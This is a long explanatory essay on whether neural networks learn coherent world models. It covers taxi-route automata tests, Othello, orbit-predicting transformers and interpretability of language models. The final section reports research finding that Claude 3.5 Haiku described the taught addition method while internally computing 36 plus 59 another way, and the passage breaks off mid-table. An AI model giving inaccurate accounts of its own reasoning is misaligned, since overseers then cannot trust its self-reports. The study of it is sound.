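A taxi ride in this data is a deterministic finite automaton, which means it has a finite number of states, and the current state and the next move together determine the next state. Each state consists of the current intersection and the destination. Two sequences of moves are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that the smallest automaton for such a system has exactly one state for each group of equivalent sequences. So two routes to the same state must allow the same continuations, and two routes to different states must differ in at least one continuation, which may be long.

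A map with four intersections shows how this becomes a test. The intersections A, B, C and D are the corners of a block, clockwise from the north-west. Two-way streets join A to B, B to C and C to D, but no street joins A and D. For simplicity, the example ignores the destination.

| Intersection | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A | East to B |
| B | West to A, south to C |
| C | North to B, west to D |
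| D | East to C |

A and D both allow only east as the next turn, but a sequence of two turns can distinguish them, because "east, south" is legal from A and not from D. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that two states share their interior, and the shortest continuations that separate them their boundary. If we consider at most two turns, the boundary of A against D contains only "east, south".

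They count a continuation as accepted by a network if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Their two measures compare what a network accepts with what the map allows:

- **Compression** uses two routes to the same state. From B, "west, east, west" and "south, north, west" both end at A. If the network accepts "east, south" after the first route but gives that last turn a probability of 0.5% after the second, the pair fails. The score is the share of pairs that pass.
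- **Distinction** uses two routes to different states, such as A and D. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

If a network treats A and D as one place and accepts "east, south" after both routes, its recall is 0. Suppose another network accepts "east, south" and "east, north" after the route to A but neither after the route to D. Its boundary includes the whole true boundary, so its recall is 1, but its precision is ½ because "east, north" is not legal from A.

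### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

On the four-intersection map, a program that always suggests reversing the last turn would get 100% on a test of legal next turns, because every street is two-way. It would not need to track the taxi's location. Vafa and colleagues give a similar example based on Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

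They also prove that a network that always identifies exactly the right set of legal next turns has recovered the whole automaton. But a network can be nearly right about the next turn without being close to right about the map. A successful probe isn't enough either, because it shows that the current intersection can be read from the network on ordinary routes but doesn't test what the network predicts many turns later.

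| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network was excellent at telling different states apart, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. When the researchers limited the continuations to a single turn, its compression score was 100%.

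### The reconstructed map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of origin and destination, had the network produce a route for each, and fed the routes to an algorithm that started with Manhattan's intersections and no streets. The algorithm added the real street if a turn was legal, but if the turn was illegal, it added a new street to whichever nearby intersection allowed it to follow the most of the remaining route.

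The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could produce such a map, the researchers took correct routes and changed the direction of one turn in some of them, so that about as many routes were wrong as in the network's output. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one.

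This control rules out isolated slips as the explanation for the impossible streets, but a driver who knows the streets and loses track of where he is could still produce them. In the control, the rest of the route after an error still fits the real next intersection, so the algorithm can repair the error by adding a short street to that intersection. A lost driver goes on to make turns that belong somewhere else, so the algorithm has to invent a street leading there.

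### Detours

For the detour test, the researchers overrode each of the network's turns with a fixed probability. A random detour substituted a random legal turn, and an adversarial detour substituted the legal turn that the network ranked least likely. The destination could still be reached after every detour. The table gives the percentage of valid routes at each detour probability.

| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
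|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a 40-turn route has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. The first network's fall from 99% to 69% therefore suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin its route.

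The researchers overrode some of the networks' turns, and performance collapsed only in the two networks trained on shortest routes. The random-walk network was unaffected until detours replaced about half its turns. Quanta Magazine wrongly reported that the researchers had blocked 1% of the streets. It said that performance "cratered" as a result, and blamed a "patchwork of conflicting best guesses".

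### Why random walks worked better

The random-walk network had far more training routes than the shortest-route network and about 17 times as many parameters. Neither difference can explain its lead over the noisy-route network, which was the same size as the random-walk network and processed more data in total (five passes through 1.7 billion items, compared with one pass through 4.7 billion). The kind of route must therefore matter a great deal.

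A likely reason is that random walks show every legal turn, while shortest routes show only useful ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* makes the same point about chess, where a network trained on good games has no way to distinguish an illegal move from a bad one. Low distinction scores are also harder to interpret as a result, because a network with a perfect map that recommended only the shortest route would reject many legal turns and so have low recall.

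However, the networks trained on shortest routes do seem to lack a good map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for a characteristic pattern of internal activity for each intersection. In the random-walk network, 99.6% of the patterns identified their intersection on at least nine visits out of ten, compared with 13% in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on noisy routes. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe had done much better on these two networks, so they do contain information about position, but apparently not in such a simple form. Both networks also represented the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded direction, the taxi followed the new one with a typical error of about 25°. Information about direction and common routes may be enough to get the taxi to its destination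 as long as nothing forces it off course.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the same measures to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. This is good evidence that its predictions depend on the board and hardly at all on the order of the moves that led to it. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When they replaced 10% of each version's moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship version's games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the other version.

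They also tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. A state is the set of seating plans that the clues so far leave open. When the clues fixed the whole plan, the models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 100%. But when two sets of clues left the same plans open, the models often treated different further clues as possible after each set. Compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression.

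These scores are weaker evidence of incoherence than they look, because a model that reasons fairly well but sometimes makes mistakes would also score low. A pair of clue sets passed only if the model gave matching verdicts on all five further clues. If a model judged each clue correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, its two verdicts on a clue would match 82% of the time, but the verdicts would match on all five clues only 37% of the time.

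### How strict the measures are

The compression test is just as strict for taxi routes. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations of the first, and the pair failed if any turn in any of them had a probability below 1% after the second. If each continuation has 60 turns, a pair has 1,800 chances to fail. If each turn independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below the limit, only about 40% of pairs would pass.

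The scores also depend on the 1% limit. With a limit of 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall, which suggests a slightly defective map rather than an incoherent one. Vafa and colleagues reply that no limit makes all the scores good, because lowering it further raises compression to 0.99 but cuts recall to 0.11. This supports their claim that the network had not recovered the map exactly, but it doesn't show how far the network is from the map.

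Whether an inexact map is good enough depends on the purpose, as Freeborn's adequacy condition implies. A network that merges A and D can still predict which turns are legal at each. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and limited time to act. Merging histories that no such agent could tell apart gives a smaller model that still correctly predicts what the agent will observe. So a coarse model can be enough for choosing the next turn. But a driver recovering from a detour may need to plan dozens of turns, which requires telling A and D apart.

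Newer tests avoid some of these problems. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* drops the probability limit and tests only whether the network's chosen move is legal after every legal sequence. It also doesn't require the network to accept every legal sequence, because no method can in general learn from examples to produce all the legal sequences and no others. The most effective opponent in its chess experiments picked the move after which the network was most likely to reply illegally. Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detours worked about as well as random moves. The best opponent made a network trained on 16 million human games play an illegal move from only about 38% of familiar openings, but from 86% of openings made up of 60 random moves.

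*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) gives partial credit by comparing the move sequences of a chosen length that are legal in the real chess position with those legal in the position a model predicts. Precision is the share of sequences legal in the predicted position that are also legal in the real one, and recall is the share of sequences legal in the real position that are also legal in the predicted one. A misplaced piece lowers the score only slightly if it affects few moves. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so researchers have to sample them, and the score depends on the length they choose.

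### A map inside the random-walk network

Vafa and colleagues inferred the map from the routes, while Beckmann and colleagues looked for it in the random-walk network's internal states. They averaged the states from many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. On new rides, the direction closest to the network's state identified the current intersection 99.7% of the time.

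They then tested whether the network used these directions. In each test, two intersections were one turn from the same destination but needed different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first, the researchers removed that intersection's direction and added the other's. The network then output the right turn for the second intersection in 93% of 200 tests. It did so in none of the tests without the change, and in 8% when the researchers used random intersections instead.

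To look for streets, the researchers added an intersection's direction to an otherwise neutral state, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 77% of 8,934 streets. Probes trained to predict where a turn leads were right 89% of the time at intersections left out of their training, and 0.03% of the time when the targets were shuffled. The researchers call the map "highly faithful", which is a little generous for the streets, but these results are far better than one would expect from the reconstructed map.

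According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. It has to fit directions for more than 4,500 intersections into a space of roughly 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap, and when the signal for the true position is weak, the network can mistake one intersection for another. This is often harmless, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions. The risk is greatest when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of rides like those used to reconstruct the map. In the latter group, they account for 57% of the rides that leave the streets.

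The same explanation fits many of the compression failures. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed, the network's internal states identified the correct shared intersection. The researchers then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the furthest, although the network still located itself correctly at the end of nearly every route. A low score may therefore mean that the network lost track of its location later, during a continuation that could be more than 80 turns long, rather than that it confused the two routes.

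But losing its place does not explain all of the model's failures. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every turn, the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so nearly a third of pairs still failed. Success under heavy adversarial detours rose only from 63% to 72%. (The 63% comes from 1,000 rides and is more reliable than the original 51%, which came from about 100.)

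Better training also reduces the failures. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that one pass through the random walks is usually not enough, and uses six. When Beckmann and colleagues tested a much smaller network trained this way, it succeeded on 78% of rides with heavy detours, but its compression score was no better. Training a network to also predict its own next internal state raised that score slightly, to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also improved compression by training networks to predict several turns at once.

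### Whether the failures show a lack of understanding

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* presents the study as a finding about generative AI in general, but the evidence concerns particular networks and properties. Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing a claim until it matches the evidence. Even among the taxi networks, whether a network has a coherent understanding depends on the routes it was trained on.

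The shortest-route network can find short routes between ordinary pairs of places. But it doesn't understand how the streets connect, because it fails the sequence tests, cannot recover from a detour and has no clear internal representation of most intersections. The same is mostly true of the noisy-route network.

An impossible street map does not show that the random-walk network lacks understanding. The network has an internal model of the streets and uses it to choose turns, which largely meets Freeborn's conditions. A defender of Vafa and colleagues could reply that a map is of little use if the network keeps losing track of its position, and that the derivation condition applies to the whole agent system, including the part that tracks position. This is a fair reason to limit the claim of understanding to rides like those in training, where the network seldom gets lost. On long rides,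 when it is far from the destination, the network still has the map but does not use it reliably.

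## Planetary orbits: predicting positions without the law of gravity

Two of the taxi networks gave good directions without a good map. Similarly, astronomers could predict where a planet would appear long before anyone could explain its path. The target system here is a planet orbiting a star, and two properties of interest are the planet's future position and the gravitational force on it. A network may understand the first without understanding the second.

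### From Brahe to Gauss

Freeborn uses the history of astronomy to show how understanding of a single target system can deepen. Tycho Brahe measured the positions of Mars and other planets very accurately before the invention of the telescope. He could predict where Mars would soon appear by interpolating between recorded positions, but he knew of no principle that explained them. Freeborn credits him with some understanding, though very little.

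Johannes Kepler found that Mars moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The Sun lies at a distance ae from the centre, where a is half the length of the ellipse and e is its eccentricity, which is zero for a circle. Kepler also found that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of a. He could derive Mars's positions from this model but had to accept the ellipse as a basic fact.

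Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by showing that it follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The full derivation is long, but Kepler's rule about periods is easy to derive for a circular orbit of radius r. The Sun's gravity gives the planet an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. Anything that goes round such a circle in time T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Setting the two equal gives

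T² = 4π²r³/(GM)

so the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance.

Newton could not fully explain why gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss's work on fields suggests a reason. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere of area 4πr² at distance r. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so it is a quarter as strong. The square comes from the three dimensions of space, and the same reasoning in four spatial dimensions would give an inverse-cube law. Each of these models omits things, such as the effects of relativity, but each explains something that the previous one assumed.

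### Structural, reductive and causal understanding

Kepler's ellipse gives a structural understanding of Mars's positions, because relations among points on the model orbit mirror relations among points on the real one. Freeborn contrasts this with reductive understanding, in which the agent derives the property from a more fundamental theory. Newton had a reductive understanding of the rule about periods, since he could derive it from the law of gravitation, whereas Kepler knew it only as a regularity in the data.

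Causal understanding requires a model that predicts what would happen if somebody changed the target system. Freeborn distinguishes this from prediction based on observation, using the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(p | X = x) is the probability of p when we observe that X has the value x, while P(p | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x.

Observing a planet's speed and changing it can lead to opposite conclusions about its distance from the Sun. The slower planets in the solar system are farther from the Sun, so if we learn that a planet is slow, we should expect it to be far away. But if something slowed Mars down, Mars would fall closer to the Sun. A table of speeds and distances supports the first inference but is misleading about the second, whereas Newton's laws support both. We can also use Newton's laws to answer questions that can't be expressed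 in terms of Kepler's laws. For example, if the Sun had twice its mass, a circular orbit that now takes 687 days would take only about 486. Freeborn mentions causal understanding as a possible extension of his account but doesn't develop it.

Freeborn also describes an ideal of scientific understanding that philosophers and scientists have often favoured, which is symbolic, reductive and unifying. A symbolic model uses explicit notation, so other people can inspect, criticise and improve it. A unifying model covers many phenomena with a few principles, as Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets. Freeborn doesn't claim that most scientific models meet this ideal. Much human understanding is tacit. For example, a physicist can catch a ball without solving any equations. Freeborn counts this as understanding, although the physicist's skill would probably fail on the Moon, where gravity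 is weaker.

### Two networks for Mars

Freeborn imagines an inventor presenting Emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network, and asks whether it could have understood Mars's orbit as Kepler did. To find out, he trained networks on a small set of Brahe's data. Twelve of the observations were made at opposition, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, and give Mars's longitude and latitude in the sky. Ten others give the Earth's direction from the Sun and Mars's direction from the Earth.

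The baseline network takes a date and returns a longitude and a latitude, which amounts to drawing two curves through the recorded points. In the Keplerian version, the network sets the parameters of an ellipse, including its eccentricity, period, size and orientation. Fixed rules then place Mars on the ellipse by Kepler's area law, subtract the Earth's position and convert the result into a longitude and latitude. This version arrived at an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a period of about 687.05 days. The modern values are about 0.093 and 687 days.

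Freeborn says that the baseline captures several real regularities, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards. It is hard to see how the baseline could have learned these loops from so few dates. Oppositions are about 780 days apart, and Mars moves backwards for only about ten weeks around each one. A curve through the recorded points could take almost any shape between them. Accuracy on withheld dates would help show whether the baseline learned the loops, but Freeborn's account of the experiment doesn't include it.

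The Keplerian version's results are less impressive than they look, because so much of the geometry was built in. The period is easy to work out from the dates alone. If oppositions come every S days on average and the Earth's year is Y days, then

1/T = 1/Y − 1/S

With S at 780 and Y at 365.25, T is about 687 days.

The eccentricity is more informative, but it doesn't show that the orbit is an ellipse. The width of an ellipse is √(1 − e²) times its length, so Mars's orbit is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long. The Sun, however, is off-centre by more than 9% of a. A circle with the Sun off-centre would therefore be a close alternative to the ellipse, but the network could not fit one. The experiment assumes Kepler's ellipse and measures its eccentricity.

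Freeborn acknowledges that the built-in geometry may reduce the credit due to the network, though he notes that Kepler didn't search through all possible curves either. But Kepler had to work out which curves were worth trying, whereas the designer gave the network the right family. An ordinary curve-fitting program with the same rules could have found the same few numbers. As with the torus, the understanding belongs to the whole agent system, and here the designer supplied most of it. Freeborn leaves open whether a more powerful network could succeed without the built-in geometry.

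### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on far more data, without building in an ellipse. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained the transformer to predict the next position in each sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide, and gave every bin its own symbol. One astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

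The network predicted positions very well. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a program that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

To find out whether the network had got from Kepler to Newton, Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when the data leave several possibilities open. Suppose we show a physicist the force on Mars at a few points in its orbit. The physicist will fill in the rest with an inverse-square law, because that is how they think about planets. The inductive bias probe looks for the same tendency in a network:

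1. Choose a world model and define its states. For a planet and its star, a state consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses.
2. Generate many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on other inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones.
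5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true states, to see what good performance would look like.

For the orbits, the researchers used 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

A network can score poorly on this probe even if training taught it something about the state. Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, using a scale on which 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. One with no Othello training before fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84. But after fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the other only 75.4%. The trained network had evidently learned something useful about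 the board that the probe did not detect.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on the force itself. Newton's law says that

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star. They first fine-tuned the network on the forces acting on the eight planets of our solar system, using 1% of the observations as examples, and its other predictions were poor. Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated pairs of a planet and a star. They also supplied the true force at two moments in each of 1,000 test pairs.

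They fed the network's test predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
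| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The oracle in this test based each prediction on the two training examples with the most similar states. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. So a system with access to the state could do the task, and the search program could find the right formula.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples are random draws from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network produced all the predictions, so the samples do not differ systematically in any way that would lead it to use different laws. More probably, its predictions fit no short formula, and the search returned a different poor fit each time. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, then m₁ is at most 0.001 and the second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet at every distance,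 so it is hardly a law. These results are good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not use Newton's law, but they provide little evidence about what it used instead.

The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of those points. The masses don't change within one solar system, so k is constant, and a model that applied F = k/r² could have worked it out from a single example. Most of the predictions of the force at the other points were poor, although the models' training texts include a great deal of physics. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces.

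### Whether the orbits reveal the force

A planet's positions may not contain enough information to determine the force on it. Dividing the force by the planet's mass, m₁, gives its acceleration, Gm₂/r², which doesn't depend on m₁, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow practically the same orbit if both are much lighter than the star. The simulated planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000, so the forces on two planets with matching orbits could differ by the same factor.

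Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. The two known forces in each test pair give the network some information about the masses. In the solar-system test, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, recording positions relative to the common centre of mass. The heavier body then moves on a smaller orbit, which reveals the ratio of the masses. The search still produced a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), although the force in it does weaken with distance. Missing information about the masses therefore cannot explain the whole failure.

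A more basic objection is that predicting positions never required the force. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation,

2πt/T = E − e sin E

where t is the time since the planet was closest to its star and E is an angle that fixes its place on the ellipse. Solving for E gives the position at any time without calculating a force. A network that worked out the ellipse from earlier positions could therefore match the training data perfectly. It would understand the planet's positions in much the way that Kepler did, and we would expect it to fail a test on forces. Failing that test doesn't show that its predictions rest on a shortcut.

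The poor results on the broader probe are harder to excuse, because the outputs in that test depended on the planet's position and velocity as well as the masses, and even Kepler's model has to represent the planet's position.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what a network learned

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, so a bad result afterwards may reflect damage done by the test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to check this. They left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its internal states. They tested the methods on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range:

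| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Internò and colleagues also found that, in the units that fine-tuning had changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass hardly changed. They attribute this to the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the mass of the Sun. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system but not the test that produced the five formulas, which used thousands of systems with stars of between half and five solar masses.

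Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on simulations of supernovae. None had learned to predict the explosion well, and a linear probe for internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the network had learned to predict internal energy from the fine-tuning examples.

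The linear probe is good evidence that the orbit network contained approximate information about the force, but it doesn't show that the network used this information to predict positions. Showing that would take an intervention like those on Othello-GPT. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe's output also isn't quite Newton's law. It adds an expression in distance and stellar mass to a 1/r² term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the two masses.

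The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they test different agent systems. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a procedure that takes a data set and returns a way of making predictions, so they count fine-tuning as part of the agent. Internò and colleagues test the trained network without further training. Both groups' results can be correct if the network holds information about the force that fine-tuning fails to use. On Freeborn's definition, the original network does not understand the force whether or not it holds this information, because it outputs only positions.

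### Inputs, context length and Newtonian forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training set-up to see what would make a transformer represent forces. They first attributed the earlier network's failure to do so to its use of bins for positions. Each bin starts out as a random list of numbers, so the network must learn which bins are close together in space. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear readout of these lists accounted for only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A network that represents positions this imprecisely will have difficulty calculating distances, and even more difficulty calculating their inverse squares.

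Fewer bins help. In a simpler test on waves, Liu and colleagues measured the share of the variation that a linear readout failed to explain, and found that it was roughly

0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of positions in the training data. Doubling the bins makes this share about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. But wider bins also make the predictions coarser.

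The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up as the network uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, and the network learned to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, networks without bins outperformed the best networks with bins at every size of training set.

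Even then, a network that could see 100 earlier positions mostly learned ellipses. Forces became prominent only when the researchers cut the context, the number of positions the network can see, to two. They measured how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could explain:

| Positions in the context | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

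A standard approximation shows why two positions favour the force. If r₀ is the planet's current position, r₋₁ the one before and Δt the time between them, the next position is roughly

r₁ = 2r₀ − r₋₁ + a(Δt)²

where a is now the acceleration. The two known positions supply everything except the acceleration, so the network has a good reason to calculate it. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

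The longer context gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Developers who chose between the two networks by accuracy alone would therefore choose the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data. If that is true, it would be a good reason to prefer the Newtonian network.

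Their task was also easier than the original one because every planet orbited the same star, so the force they probed for depended only on the planet's position. Their evidence, too, comes only from probes. They chose a context of two because they already knew that in Newtonian mechanics the next position depends on the last two. As with Freeborn's ellipse, this raises the question of how much credit the network deserves, but the hint is much smaller because it sets only how many past positions the network uses, not the law that relates them. Vafa and colleagues cite a case with more help, in which Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of network and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

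In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and trained transformers of about the original size on 100,000 single-planet systems. They trained some of these transformers to also report physical quantities such as force, energy and angular momentum. Training on angular momentum improved the forecasts, even though the network does not use that extra output when it generates an orbit. For a planet, constant angular momentum amounts to Kepler's law of equal areas, which Kepler knew before the law of gravity was discovered. Christou and colleagues also found that a network can become better at reporting a physical quantity, or at estimating acceleration from moment to moment, without becoming more reliable over a long forecast.

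## Language models whose explanations do not match what they do

The small networks discussed so far output only moves, turns, numbers or positions. A large language model can also explain itself in words, and people may judge its understanding by those explanations. Freeborn postpones language models because they raise two questions. The first is whether the model understands human language, and the second is whether that understanding, if it exists, also gives it an understanding of the world. He wants them answered in that order, thinks each needs its own evidence and bridge principles, and believes people have confused the debate by mixing them up.

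Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The ball fell for two seconds, so it dropped about". A model that understands English will supply a distance, and if it also understands falling, the distance will be close to 20 metres. Any English speaker can check the first ability, but checking the second takes some physics. The bridge principles also differ, because text is part of the target system when the target is language, but a model trained on text is connected to falling objects only through people who watched them fall and wrote about what they saw.

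A model could be good at adding and bad at explaining how to add, or the reverse, because explaining is a use of language and adding is arithmetic. Researchers have found models that add correctly but describe their method incorrectly, and models that define a concept correctly but misapply it.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding in language models into three tiers, each with its own mechanism. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Its mechanism is a feature, a direction in the model's internal states like the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT. A layer can hold more features than it has units if their directions overlap slightly, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. Researchers used this method to find the Golden Gate Bridge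 feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Tarng and colleagues identified another feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes.

The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects features to form facts. Beckmann and Queloz hold that most facts are stored in the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, which works alongside attention and processes the information at one position. Once a model has combined "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the basketball player, the weights of a later layer can turn that feature into one for basketball. Researchers who traced the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" through Claude 3.5 found two pathways. One responded to "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of sports in general, while the other responded to the name,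 raised the score of basketball and lowered the alternatives. For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz rely on evidence from Othello-GPT.

The top tier is principled understanding, in which a compact circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main evidence is the rotation algorithm for modular addition. They also describe a simpler circuit, the induction head, which completes repeated sequences. When "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, one attention component marks "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a second component finds the word with that mark and raises the score of "Jordan". The circuit works just as well on random symbols. Beckmann and Queloz do not count the induction head as principled understanding, because it connects no facts, but it shows that a model can learn a general procedure.

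Learning a principle in training is different from working out a new one on the spot. Beckmann and Queloz thought language models were much weaker at the second, and cited the models' difficulties with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. That evidence has dated quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this model had scored 97.5% on the first version.

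The three tiers leave Freeborn's second question open. A link between "Michael Jordan" and "basketball" could encode a fact about a man or a fact about which words people write together. Both facts predict the same next word as long as the training texts are accurate. Arithmetic is an easier case because the right answer to a sum does not depend on what people usually write.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

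Researchers at Anthropic traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's internal states into features and worked out which features fed into which. They found two pathways running at the same time:

- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a feature for sums near 92.
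- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, the rough estimate can be off by as much as 4 and still lead to the right answer. Beckmann and Queloz mention another pathway that identifies the last two digits as 95, so the model may have more than one way to reach the same result.

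The last-digit pathway uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, as most people do when they add. That table has 100 entries, whereas a table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would have 10,000.

The feature that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, and that it has learned something more general than how to complete written sums.

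The model can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. Given the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to answer 9. But other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

### The method the model reported

When the researchers then asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach. They also traced the answer in this longer exchange and found the same features as before.

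| Step | Method the model described | Method the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
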